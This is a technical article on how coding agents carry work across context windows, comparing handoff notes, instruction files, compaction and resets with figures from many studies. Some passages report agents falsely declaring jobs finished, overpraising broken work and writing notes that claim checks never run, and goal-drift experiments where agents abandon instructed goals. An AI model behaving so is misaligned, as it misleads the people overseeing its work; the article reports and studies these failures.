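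| Model | Note | Resolve rate | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | No | 28.1% | 54.9 | 89.4K |
| Trained | No | 30.2% | 47.9 | 76.2K |
| Untrained | Yes | 31.8% | 41.2 | 66.7K |
| Trained | Yes | 33.3% | 35.4 | 61.6K |

On this benchmark, the note cuts the untrained model's steps by 25%, while training without a note cuts them by 13%. These figures probably overstate the note's benefit a little, because Li and colleagues rewrote the instructions for writing it after they had seen their first results on the benchmark. Almost all of the benefit comes from related tasks. When the second task was linked to the first, the note cut the untrained model's steps from 59.2 to 40.3 and raised its resolve rate from 31.6% to 36.8%. When the tasks were not linked, the number of steps barely changed and the resolve rate stayed at 19.6%.

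The loss is likely to differ by model. On ChainSWE, Claude Opus 5.5 resolved 38.5% of tasks both with and without the note. The note cut its average steps from 12.6 to 11.8 and its cost per session from about 24 cents to 20. Li and colleagues ran Opus only once per task, so they could easily have missed a gain or loss of a few points, but a model that needs only a dozen steps has little relearning to skip.

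The note's effect also depends on the harness. When Li and colleagues moved the untrained 27B model to OpenHands, another open-source harness, the note raised the resolve rate from 10.6% to 16.5%, a larger gain than in the original harness. It also raised the average number of steps from 33.8 to 38.6 and raw tokens by 38%. A reset there would have saved tokens but resolved fewer tasks, the reverse of the pattern for Opus. All the main experiments used Python projects, and nobody has yet shown how the note affects results after dozens of sessions on the same repository.

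### Why studies of instruction files disagree

An instruction file such as AGENTS.md can preserve knowledge between sessions without a memory system. A person can write it and review every change, so it suits a policy that discards whatever agents write for themselves. More than 60,000 open-source repositories have one, but the evidence on whether these files help is mixed.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 new tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written instruction files. Model-generated instruction files lowered the average resolve rate by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second, neither a significant change, and raised costs by 20% and 23%. Developer-written files raised the resolve rate by 2.4 points, also not a significant change (p = 0.21), and raised costs by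 up to 19%.

Khatri tested agents on 17 tasks from three projects with no instructions, with the full file in the context, and with the wiki. Claude Code passed 53.3% of runs with no instructions and 55.6% with either the full file or the wiki. Codex passed 58.8% with no instructions, 56.9% with the full file and 52.9% with the wiki. But Lulla and colleagues (2026), whose results Khatri summarises, found that instruction files made Codex faster and reduced its output tokens.

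Neither of the two studies that measured success found a clear effect, and neither could rule out a small one. Khatri estimates that a study would need 120 to 200 tasks to detect even a ten-point difference reliably. In two near misses he examined, the agent didn't lack any fact that an instruction file would have contained, which suggests why the effect is small. One agent built the whole of a compiler optimisation but introduced a bug in it. The other retried after a failed login when the task called for renewing the login beforehand.

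The real disagreement is about cost, and several things could explain it.

One possible reason the results differ is that the researchers measured different things. Lulla and colleagues measured running time and output tokens, while Gloaguen and colleagues measured total cost, which includes the instruction file every time the harness sends it. That can't fully explain the difference, because the agents in the second study also took more steps and, on the two models where the researchers checked, used more reasoning tokens.

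The content of the instruction file probably matters more, because agents follow it. An instruction to test thoroughly makes the agent run more tests, which raises the bill. A note that the test suite takes 20 minutes makes the agent run it less often and finish sooner. Overviews of the code's layout did little to reduce cost or time, since they only repeat what a few searches would show. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents with an instruction file reached the relevant files no sooner than agents without one, and a small model, GPT-5.1 mini, took longer because it kept searching for and rereading a file that was already in its context.

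Khatri suggests, as a third explanation, that the studies used different tasks. An instruction file can change the result only on a task that an agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Of the 15 tasks he gave to both agents, six were borderline in this way for exactly one of them, so a set of tasks that shows an effect for Codex could miss one for Claude. This is plausible, but he couldn't test it on the earlier studies' tasks, and it explains differences in success better than differences in cost. He also describes Gloaguen and colleagues' work as a study of Claude, but three of their four combinations used Codex or Qwen Code. Costs rose for the Codex models too, so the disagreement between the studies isn't simply a difference between the two companies' agents.

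CoReMem's notes saved more steps than these files did, perhaps because they were more specific. An agent wrote each note just after working in the code, and half of the test tasks returned to the same files. A general instruction file has to serve every task, so any given line in it is irrelevant to most of them. For someone who plans to discard context, the easiest protection is probably a short instruction file that lists what a newcomer could not find out quickly, such as slow commands, unusual tools and team decisions, and leaves out descriptions of the folders.

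### The developer's time

Nobody had to explain anything twice in these experiments, so they show which facts a developer would have to supply again, but not how long that takes or how often it happens.

The developer's time can cost more than the tokens even when each explanation is short. Suppose a developer starts ten sessions a day and opens each with a 20-second reminder about the approved backend and the slow tests. The reminders take a little over three minutes a day, which costs $3.33 at the $60 an hour used earlier. The note that Li and colleagues tested saved about three cents a session with Opus, or 30 cents over ten sessions. Twenty seconds is a guess, but the two amounts would be equal only if each reminder took just under two seconds.

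Forgetting to give the reminder costs more. If the agent then picks the wrong backend and the developer spends ten minutes finding and correcting it in review, that mistake costs $10, as much as three days of reminders. A developer can avoid both costs by taking a few minutes to write the fact into an instruction file, but only after noticing that an agent needs it. People who have worked on a project for years often don't notice, because they no longer think of such facts as information. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the developer-written files in their sample averaged 641 words, and that eight of the 12 included an overview of the code, which the agents could have found for themselves.

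## How to carry one long task across several context windows

The studies of coding agents mostly measured how much a finished session helps the next one. An agent can also fill its context window before it finishes a task, and the harness then has to remove some of the context. The harness can delete old tool output, compact the conversation, or reset the context with a handoff note.

### What each method keeps and costs

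The simplest method is to delete old tool output. Much of a coding agent's context consists of files it has opened, search results and test logs, so the harness replaces the older ones with a short placeholder. The agent keeps the rest of the conversation, including its own reasoning, the commands it ran and everything the user wrote. It can still see that it read a certain file, and it can open the file again if it needs the contents.

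To write a compaction summary, the model must read the whole window once more. After a reset, the new session has only the standing instructions, the files on disk and the handoff note.

| Method | What the agent still has | What it loses | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting old output | Its own steps, the user's messages, recent output | The contents of files and logs it read earlier | Writing the cache again, rereading some files |
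| Compaction | A summary, sometimes with the latest steps in full | Anything the summary leaves out | A model call for the summary, writing the cache again |
| Reset with a note | The note and the files on disk | The rest of the conversation | Writing the note, re-onboarding, a more complex harness |

The difference in token costs is smaller than it looks. This comparison uses the price weights and 150K-token context from the earlier cost example, and assumes that 10K of those tokens are standing instructions and 100K are old tool output.

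- Deleting the old output leaves 50K tokens. The instructions stay in the cache, but the other 40K come after the first deletion, so the harness has to write them to the cache again. The total is about 51K weighted tokens.
- Compaction to a 5K summary requires one last reading of the full window (15K), the summary itself (25K, because output is expensive) and loading the new context (7K). That makes 47K.
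- A reset with a 1K note comes to 22K on the same reckoning.

At Claude Sonnet 5.5's price, these are about 10, 9 and 4 cents. The reset loses its advantage once the new session has to reread about three 5K-token files, so the choice depends mainly on whether the agent still finishes the task.

All of these methods require deciding what to discard before anyone can know what the agent will need, as Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out. The company's hosted service avoids this by keeping a full log of the session outside the context window. The harness can fetch any part of the log, such as the steps just before a particular action, so information left out of a poor summary can still be recovered. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), a design for passing work between different coding agents, works similarly. A fresh agent starts with short files on the current state, the open tasks, and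 past decisions with their reasons, and looks up parts of the log only when it needs them.

A log like this is also stored memory. A developer who wants ephemeral context can still use one within a task, but has to delete it when the task ends. Otherwise, later sessions could read everything the developer meant to discard.

### How Anthropic adopted resets and then dropped them

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes a harness for jobs that take hours or days. It compares the problem to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

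A summary of *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* describes two failures that the harness had to prevent. Agents tried to build a whole application at once, ran out of context partway through, and left broken code with no explanation. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see the existing work and declare the whole job finished.

Anthropic gave the first session a prompt of its own. This initializer agent turned a short request, such as building a copy of Slack, into a set of files:

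- a list of features, with a flag on each to record whether it passes its tests
- a progress file
- a Git repository, which keeps a history of every change to the code
- a script that sets up the application

Every later session worked on a piece of the project and then updated the records. Because agents worked on one feature at a time, they were less likely to run out of context with everything half built. The flags showed what was unfinished, so a new session had less reason to call the project complete. The conference series AI Engineer notes that the team stored the feature list as JSON, a rigid data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it. Anthropic says the progress file and the Git history let a new session quickly work out where things stood. The set-up script kept each session from starting with a broken application, an advantage that one engineer stressed in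 coverage by InfoQ (2026).

This harness ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also began to wrap up its work early as its context window filled, apparently because it was nearing what it took to be its limit. Engineers call this behaviour "context anxiety". In a later post, Anthropic reports that compaction alone did not fix it. Compaction shortened the history but continued the same session, so the model could still wrap up early. A reset gave the model a clean start, so resets became essential to the design, though they made the harness more complicated and added tokens and delay to every run.

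Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped behaving this way. The engineer who wrote the post removed the resets and ran each agent as one continuous session, with automatic compaction when the context grew too long. *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight". With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into single-feature stages. The model then stayed on task for more than two hours while building a music production program. The whole run took about four hours and $124.

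How much a reset helps or hurts therefore depends on the model. Suppose a developer had adopted resets for safety reasons in the autumn of 2025. The resets would have improved long tasks on Sonnet 4.5 as a side effect, but a few weeks later, on Opus 4.5, they would have been mostly overhead. Anthropic concludes more generally that each part of a harness is based on an assumption about what the model can't do by itself, and that these assumptions go out of date. Developers should therefore measure the effect of resets again when they change models.

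The evidence behind this history is thin. The posts contain no success rates with and without resets, and the project that dropped resets also added a planning agent and a separate agent to check the work. The company has released several models since Opus 4.6, and this account doesn't cover them. It also doesn't show that Opus 4.5 no longer needed to discard context, since compaction still removed most of the old context.

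Memory loss only partly explains why agents declared work finished too early. They also tended to praise their own work even when it was mediocre, so the later harness had a separate checker. In the music program, the checker found a record button that switched on and off but captured no sound, even though the agent that built it had worked in one continuous session without a handoff.

### What the controlled comparisons found

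*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared deletion with summarising on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software repair tasks, using five model set-ups. Agents that deleted old tool output cost half as much to run as agents that kept everything, and they solved as many tasks as agents that summarised, sometimes slightly more. Combining the two methods cost 7% less than deletion alone and 11% less than summarising alone.

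Deletion probably does well on code because the files are still on disk, so an agent that deletes something it needs can read it again. It should do worse where the agent can't easily repeat an observation, for example because a web page has changed or a test takes an hour.

*Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) reports results for two Anthropic features. Context editing deletes old tool calls and results as the window fills, and a memory tool lets the agent save notes in files. On an internal set of search tasks, context editing alone improved performance by 29%, and the two together improved it by 39%. These gains are relative. If the plain agent had solved 50 of 100 tasks, context editing would have raised that to about 65 and both features to about 70, so most of the benefit came from deleting old material. In a 100-turn search test, context editing also cut token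 use by 84% and let the agent finish work that would otherwise have overflowed its window.

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed comparison of notes with compaction in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*. They built the Coding Agent Memory Gym, a set of long tasks that a small model can't complete within its window of about 30K tokens. In the shopping tasks, the agent makes six purchases in a row, and the harness clears the transcript after each one. A later request may depend on an earlier choice, such as a colour the customer confirmed in the first purchase. The other tasks are code repairs, web research and machine-learning experiments.

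A reset in the Gym works like this:

1. When the window is nearly full, or a purchase ends, the harness asks the agent to write or update a continuation file of at most 8 kilobytes.
2. If the file is valid, the harness clears the conversation.
3. The new context contains the task, the instructions for the tools and the path of the file, but not its contents. The agent has to open it.
4. Any other notes the agent has saved also remain on disk, along with its work.

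Luo and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, by rewarding them for finishing tasks. The training was the same except that the second copy compacted its context. For each task type, the table shows the share of 128 test tasks that each version completed (for shopping, the share of purchases).

| Version | Shopping | Code repair | Web research | ML experiments | Average |
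|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, notes in files | 11.6% | 10.9% | 36.7% | 10.2% | 17.4% |
| Trained, compaction | 97.5% | 19.5% | 50.8% | 24.2% | 48.0% |
| Trained, notes in files | 97.1% | 26.6% | 55.5% | 38.3% | 54.4% |

Notes beat compaction by 6.4 points on average (95% interval 3.3 to 9.5). The gap was clear on code repair and machine learning, but not on the other two kinds of task. Five training runs of each version gave a similar result, averaging 55.3% with notes and 47.1% with compaction.

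The handoff note alone did not beat a summary. When Luo and colleagues trained a version that could write only the continuation file, it averaged 41.8%, which is worse than compaction. The advantage came from the other notes, which the agent wrote as it worked. That seems plausible, because an agent that writes everything down at the last moment has to decide all at once what to put in a single short file, while one that keeps notes can record each finding when it makes it.

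They also tested how much the notes helped. They stopped each eligible test run just after its first reset and continued it three times from the same state: with its own notes, with blank files, and with notes of the same length from another task of the same type. Compared with the run's own notes, blank files lowered the average success rate by 14.1 points (29.4 in shopping), and another task's notes lowered the average by 11.5 points. The drop may have been slightly smaller with another task's notes because they still contained some general procedure, or the difference may be chance.

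This is close to the paired design described earlier, and the agent's other files stayed in place, so 14 points is a fair estimate of what this model loses when a reset deletes its notes. It probably overstates the loss for a model that never had notes to rely on, because such a model might learn to leave more of its reasoning in the code or the output files.

In the raw results on code repair, the trained model solved 22 of the 34 tasks that stayed within one window, but only 12 of the 94 that crossed into another. Most of that gap can't be attributed to the reset, because harder tasks also run longer. In all 94 of those longer tasks, the agent wrote its continuation file and read it back. About 62% of its code-repair failures were finished repairs that failed the hidden tests, and in nearly all the rest, the agent ran out of its 40 permitted actions.

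*Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used a different training method, in which a larger model scored every token the small one wrote, including its notes, and the small one learned to match the larger one. The tasks now included office work and website building, but no web research. With notes in files, the trained model averaged 64.6%, up from 45.3% before training. Versions that used compaction or special memory tools instead of files scored 16 to 17 points lower, so they gained very little from the training.

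Luo and colleagues attribute this to familiarity, because both models had seen far more ordinary file editing in their original training than the formats that compaction and memory tools require. Before this training, memory operations made up 21.6% of the small model's actions when it used files and 5.9% under compaction, so the larger model had more to correct. If they are right, the result depends as much on which format is easy to teach as on whether a reset is better than a summary. A company that trains its models heavily on compaction could get the opposite result. No model trained in either paper had more than 9 billion parameters.

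The harness also affected the scores a great deal. The untrained 4B model scored 11.6% on shopping in the first paper and 77.3% in the second, which used the same 720 products with a revised tool format. That gap is far larger than the difference between notes and compaction in either paper.

The trained model's note-taking still worked outside its training conditions. When the harness cleared the context without waiting for a valid continuation file, the average fell only from 64.6% to 62.6%. On Terminal-Bench, an outside test of command-line tasks, the agent wrote 337 notes and read 329 of them after exactly one reset.

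### What a bad handoff looks like

A poor handoff shows up in the next session's log. The agent reopens files the last session already read, tries a repair that already failed, or proposes an option the user rejected for a reason nobody recorded. If the user doesn't notice, the agent may go ahead with the rejected option.

In one machine-learning task from the Gym papers, the agent spent fifteen actions on a script that kept failing. At the reset, it saved its continuation file as an unfilled template, so the line for the next step read "NEXT_ACTION". In the new session, the agent read the script instead, noticed that the script used the same half of the data for training and testing, and rewrote it. The script was working five actions after the reset. The agent could recover without notes because the whole problem was visible in one file. The fresh context may also have helped, since some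 models do worse as their context grows.

During a repair to Scrapy, a web-scraping tool, the continuation file recorded the fix and the test script. It also noted that the script still failed because the test machine couldn't look up web addresses, not because of the code. Without that note, the agent would have seen a failing test in the next session and might have used much of its remaining budget looking for a bug that didn't exist.

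A false note can be worse than a blank one. Luo and colleagues describe a plumbing business's website whose cards overflow the page in a preview at phone width. One version of the note records that the defect is unresolved and that nobody has checked a repair, while another falsely records that the agent checked the mobile layout. The website's files are the same in both cases, but a session that reads the false note has no reason to look at the page again.

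In the structured notes that KC and Budathoki used in their interrupted-task experiment, the harness fills in the facts it can observe, such as the changed files, the last test command and its result. The model adds its understanding of the problem, any remaining uncertainties and a recommended next step. The model's part can still be wrong, but the model can't record a passing result for a test that never ran.

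### A poor note and a good one

Return to the failing payment test, where the user has ruled out any change to the currency module. Two repairs have failed, and the agent is halfway through the third when the window fills. A poor note might read:

> The payment test is failing because of a rounding error in refunds. I tried a couple of approaches and made good progress on a fix in `refunds.py`. The next step is to finish the fix and make sure the tests pass.

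Every sentence of this is true. The new session opens the test and the refund code, and traces the error to `currency.py`, which rounds each line of a refund too early. The agent makes the obvious one-line repair in that file and the tests pass, but this is the one change the user ruled out. A stronger model would probably make the same mistake sooner. If the agent chooses a different repair, it may well pick one that has already failed.

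A better note for the same moment:

> The goal is to make `test_refund_total` pass without breaking any other test. The total is a cent off because `currency.py` rounds each line of a refund before adding them up. The user said nobody may change `currency.py` this month, so the workaround in `refunds.py` is deliberate. Rounding in `invoice.py` failed because it breaks the tax report, which needs unrounded amounts, and adding the missing cent to the last line failed because it breaks the ledger check. `refunds.py` now adds up the lines before it calls `currency.py`, and full refunds work. The last run of `pytest tests/test_payments.py -q` had one failure, `test_partial_refund`. The full suite has not been run since the change. The next steps are to make the same change for partial refunds and then run the full suite.

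The good note takes about 250 tokens, which costs roughly a third of a cent on Claude Sonnet 5.5. If the poor note leads the next session to repeat one failed repair over eight turns, with 40K tokens of context, 10K of new reading and 3K of output, the repeated work costs about 12 cents, nearly forty times as much as the good note. Undoing a change to the currency module would cost far more because it would take a reviewer's time.

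If the note has to be shorter, it should keep the limit and the failed repairs, because the next session can't learn either from the code. Summaries can also lose safety rules. The ten-line notes in CoReMem instead recorded only what a command or a file had shown, which suits a finished task better than a half-finished one.

*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a test for a handoff note. The user saves the note, starts a clean session with only that note, and asks the agent to name the completed work, the open issues and the next check. If the user has to fill in an answer, the note lacks a section. The handbook's rule is that a new session "must not need to know what happened, only what is true". Failed attempts still belong in the note, because the handbook warns that a session with a gap in its note will propose a rejected approach again. They can be written as facts about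 the present, such as "Rounding in `invoice.py` breaks the tax report", without the story of how the last session found out.

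## When a fresh context does better than a long one

A good handoff note limits what an agent loses in a reset, but the reset can also improve the work. A model's accuracy often falls as its context grows, even when all the text still fits in the window. This long-context degradation is separate from the context anxiety that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrap up early. Where the degradation is large, a developer who discards context for safety reasons loses less than the earlier comparisons suggest, and may get better results.

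### Why extra text can do harm

To produce each token, a model assigns weights to the tokens already in its context, a step called attention. In any one such calculation the weights add up to one, so irrelevant text can draw weight away from the text that matters. Suppose the one relevant token scores 1,000 times as high as each irrelevant token. Its share of the weight is

1,000 ÷ (1,000 + number of irrelevant tokens)

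which comes to 50% among 1,000 irrelevant tokens and about 1% among 100,000. Real models run many of these calculations at once and learn to score relevant text more sharply, so their accuracy falls much less than this.

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes models as having an "attention budget" that every new token depletes. It gives two reasons. A context of n tokens contains n² relationships between pairs of tokens. Training data also contains more short texts than long ones, so models are trained less on connecting distant passages. The company expects performance to decline gradually as the context grows. This is an engineering explanation, without an experiment that separates the two causes.

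The content of the extra text also makes a difference. A passage that nearly answers a question can lead the model to the wrong answer, and the model's own early guesses can steer what it writes afterwards. The position of a passage sometimes matters too.

### Irrelevant text and near matches

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) is the best-known test of how context length alone affects models. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, keeping each question the same and changing only the amount of text around the answer. Chroma develops retrieval software, which picks out a few relevant passages for a model to read, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts work badly. However, the experiment's design is simple, and Chroma published the code.

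In the first test, models had to find a sentence that answered a question, hidden at one of 11 positions in texts of eight different lengths. In short texts, the better models found the sentence even when it only loosely resembled the question. Accuracy fell as the texts got longer, and it fell faster when the resemblance was loose.

They then added distractors, which were sentences on the same topic that didn't answer the question. For example, the question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and a distractor gave the best advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, with larger drops in longer texts. GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong answer, while Claude models more often said they couldn't find an answer. A coding agent's context contains a lot of similar text, such as old versions of files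 and output from tests that have since changed.

In the test most relevant to resets, each model answered 306 questions about past chats twice, once with the whole history (about 113,000 tokens) and once with only the relevant passages (about 300 tokens). Every model did clearly better with only the relevant passages. The gap was largest for the Claude models because they often declined to answer from the full history, as Claude Sonnet did in Wang's test. These results overstate what a developer could gain by discarding context, because the researchers already knew which passages mattered.

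The position of the target text had a less consistent effect. Accuracy in the hidden-sentence test hardly varied across the 11 positions. When models had to copy out up to 10,000 repeated words with one odd word among them, they placed the odd word most accurately if it came near the start. Models also did better when the researchers shuffled the surrounding sentences into random order than when the text was a coherent essay. Chroma doesn't explain the shuffling result or the overall decline, but the shuffling result is a reason to doubt that the number of tokens alone determines how much performance declines.

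### Tasks that arrive a piece at a time

Users seldom state everything they want in the first message. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split instructions into small pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one turn at a time. In one example, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, then adds in later messages how many snowballs he makes in an hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt. The study covered 15 models, 600 instructions and six kinds of task, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, the models performed 39% worse than when they received the whole instruction at once.

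For two of the models, the researchers also tested ways to recover the loss. The table shows average scores on four kinds of task.

| How the task reaches the model | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces as a list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with a full recap at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
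| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

In this experiment, a fresh conversation that opened with the full list of requirements recovered about 94% of GPT-4o's loss, while a recap of the same list at the end of the old conversation recovered about half. Since the model had the same requirements in both cases, the remaining gap of 14 points comes from the old conversation, which was still in the context after the recap.

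The transcripts suggest why. Models tended to answer in full before they had all the requirements, filling the gaps with guesses. When new information contradicted an answer, they still built on it, so their answers grew longer and kept the wrong assumptions. They also gave more weight to the first and last turns than to the ones between. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did no better, and their replies were about a third longer, which left more room for assumptions.

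Most of the loss was in reliability. The score in a model's best runs fell by 16%, but the gap between its best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then try again in a new conversation. They didn't test the consolidation step, since the lists in the experiment came from the researchers. A model that has lost track could easily list its own guesses among the user's requirements, so the user should check the list.

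The translation task showed no such loss. When the user supplied a document two sentences at a time, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored about as well as when they received the whole document at once. Each new pair of sentences left the earlier translations valid, so the models had no early mistake to build on.

### Results on newer models

Those experiments used models that companies have since replaced. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues) reports a similar test, run in September 2026 on 414 tasks. Across eight models, average accuracy was 91.7% when the task came in one message and 55.4% when it came over several turns. The average includes some small, old models, but the newer ones also lost accuracy. The table gives results for the four newest commercial models on school maths problems and short programming tasks. In the last column, the user also asks two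 clarifying questions that change nothing.

| Model | Maths, one message | Maths, several turns | Code, one message | Code, several turns | Code, several turns with clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95% | 77% | 96% | 93% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97% | 73% | 99% | 99% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98% | 56% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95% | 65% | 97% | 88% | 58% |

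Models hold up much better on code than on maths, perhaps because developers now train them heavily on programming conversations. This robustness seems fragile, though, since Gemini's and Claude's scores fell after two harmless questions. The benchmark's database results are less trustworthy, because five of the eight models scored 42% or 43% over several turns despite large differences in ability. That looks more like a limit in the test than a weakness the models share.

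The same study tested what happens when a user proposes a change and then rejects it. For example, in a price calculation for four bags, the user considers two and then decides to stay with four. Rejected proposals lowered accuracy over several turns by a further 8 points, although the task was unchanged. The models often used the rejected number.

Rejected proposals also lowered accuracy by 7.5 points when the whole exchange was in a single message, so a fresh session can make the same mistake if its handoff note retells the discussion. The note should list the current requirements and any failed repairs, but leave out requirements the user considered and dropped.

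Other recent tests point the same way but measure the effect less cleanly:

- In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 74.7% of opening requests and 68.6% of second follow-ups. Its score had been about three points lower on the first follow-up, so the loss didn't grow steadily with the conversation. The model that judged the answers couldn't see the evidence from earlier requests, which may have made some good answers look unsupported.
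- In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' question threads, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 after the opening question. Later questions differ from opening ones, so some of that drop may reflect harder questions.
- In *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of personal assistants that must use evidence from a person's history, GPT-5 stayed correct on 76 of 100 items through all three stages of conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5 degraded more, increasingly by confusing where a piece of evidence came from.

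The loss therefore persists in newer models, but its size depends heavily on the model and the kind of task. The tests also used mostly short conversations and did not include the strongest models now on sale. A developer who runs agents with 150K tokens of context would have to measure the effect in that setting.

### Goals that drift within a session

Accumulated text can also change what an agent tries to do. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, each running a simulated investment fund. The standing instructions gave the agent the main goal of minimising its portfolio's carbon emissions, but told it to pursue profit first until the fund reached a certain size. The researchers then measured how fully the agent returned to its main goal.

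Most agents did worse the longer the profit phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted notably only when the longest phase (64 steps, around 90,000 tokens) was combined with messages that urged it towards profit. Even then, it bought the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones.

To find the cause, the researchers changed what was in the context:

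1. They replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the instructions explained little of it.
2. They replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of such replies, as it would if the agent were copying the pattern of its past behaviour. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, so the researchers call the evidence suggestive.
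3. They emptied the context at the end of the profit phase but kept the instructions and the portfolio. Drift no longer increased with the length of the phase.

The last change, a reset of the agent's context, removed the trend even though the agent still held a portfolio full of the wrong stocks. The problem therefore lay in the record of past actions, not in the situation those actions had created. This case also favoured forgetting, because the instructions contained everything the agent needed to know.

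Newer models resist this kind of pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the fund simulation with models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But this resistance often failed when the models took over a session in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and some others identified the right goal but didn't fully act on it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the fund tests.

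Another experiment changed the goal in the standing instructions partway through a session. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the version that reasons before it answers usually switched. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better. Still, the results give developers two reasons to prefer a fresh context over a long transcript. An agent given another agent's full history may inherit its drift, and a new instruction may not take full effect in a session that began under an old one.

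A reset won't remove a mistaken goal that the old session has already written into a file or a handoff note.

### Eighty-nine tasks in one session

*Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) reports the strongest apparent counterexample. GPT-5.4 worked through all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in a single session that processed more than 80 million tokens. Average accuracy over five such runs was 68.25%, compared with 68.40% when each task had its own fresh session. Results on three other benchmarks differed by at most three points, in either direction.

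The agent labelled each stretch of work in the session as exploration or action and listed the exploration that each action relied on. Whenever the context exceeded 80,000 tokens, the software deleted old material in a fixed order. It started with finished actions, whose effects were already on disk, and removed exploration only after the actions that depended on it. It never deleted the user's messages. At the end of each exploration, the agent wrote a short description of what it had learned, which the software kept when it deleted the rest. Unlike compaction, the deletion itself didn't need a model call.

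The study therefore shows that an agent can work for a long time in a well-managed context of moderate length, but it doesn't show that a long context is harmless. The context limit was about 30% of the model's window, and Semenov and Dorofeev give no accuracy figure for a session that kept everything. The 80 million tokens probably include the same text counted many times. If every request carried a full 80,000-token context, 1,000 requests, or only about 11 per task, would reach that total.

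The agent that started each task with an empty context scored the same as the one that had just finished 88 others, because the tasks were independent and earlier work didn't help with later work. But treating the 445 attempts on each side as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly six points either way, so the study could have missed a modest gain or loss from keeping the context.

The software kept every user message, so the instructions for dozens of finished tasks were still in the context near the end of a run, yet accuracy was no lower overall. This suggests that old text does not always do harm. Finished requests may confuse a model less than abandoned changes to the current request.

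With a context limit of about 50,000 tokens, accuracy was the same as with limits above 120,000, and costs were up to three times lower. But tasks took up to twice as long, because the agent forgot too much and had to explore the same code again.

The researchers also ran a small comparison on linked tasks in three real projects, once with their method and once with compaction. On the Linux kernel, the agent that used compaction had to rediscover details from the first task before it could finish the second. Their method cost 23% less overall, though its agent later got stuck in a loop and needed a person's help. The researchers didn't test a fresh session for each linked task, so the comparison doesn't show what discarding all context would have cost.

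### Deciding when to restart

Some signs that a session is doing worse than a fresh one would:

- The agent repeats a search or a repair that already failed in the same session.
- It follows a requirement that the user has withdrawn, or the user has to make the same correction twice.
- Each new answer is a longer version of the last one, with the old mistake still in it.
- The user has changed the goal since the session began.
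- The session began with another model's transcript, and the work has moved away from the instructions.

None of these proves that the context is at fault. The task may simply be hard, or the agent may have had one bad run. A developer can check by giving the same next step to both sessions:

1. Save the current state of the project, and make a copy for each run.
2. Write a short brief with the contents of a good handoff note. Take the requirements from the user's own messages, not from the agent's account of them.
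3. Pick a small next step with a clear result, such as making one test pass. If the step would affect the outside world, ask for the proposed action without letting the agent carry it out.
4. Run the step in a copy of the old session, and in a new session that has only the brief and the files.
5. Repeat both runs, up to three times if the first results agree or the decision is important.

If only the fresh session succeeds, restarting is the better choice. If both succeed, a restart is worthwhile when enough work remains to make up for re-onboarding, which was about ten turns in the earlier token example. If only the old session succeeds, the developer can find out what information the fresh one lacked, add it to the brief and try once more. If too much is missing to write down, it's better to stay in the old session and compact its context. If both fail, a restart won't fix the problem,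 and the task, the model or the instructions should change.

In the earlier example, the existing context is 150K tokens and a fresh session needs ten turns to rebuild 50K. If the next step takes five turns and 2K tokens of output, one pair of runs uses about 218K weighted tokens, or 44 cents on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and three pairs cost about $1.30. At the earlier rate for a person's time, the check is worth running whenever a wrong choice could waste more than a minute or two.

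A few paired runs can't measure a small difference, but they can detect a large one. Suppose the old session would get the step right 55% of the time and a fresh one 92%, close to the averages in the 2026 test of tasks that arrive in pieces. In a single pair, only the fresh session gets it right 41% of the time, only the old one does 4% of the time, and otherwise they tie. Over three pairs, the fresh session comes out ahead about 74% of the time and the old one about 4%.

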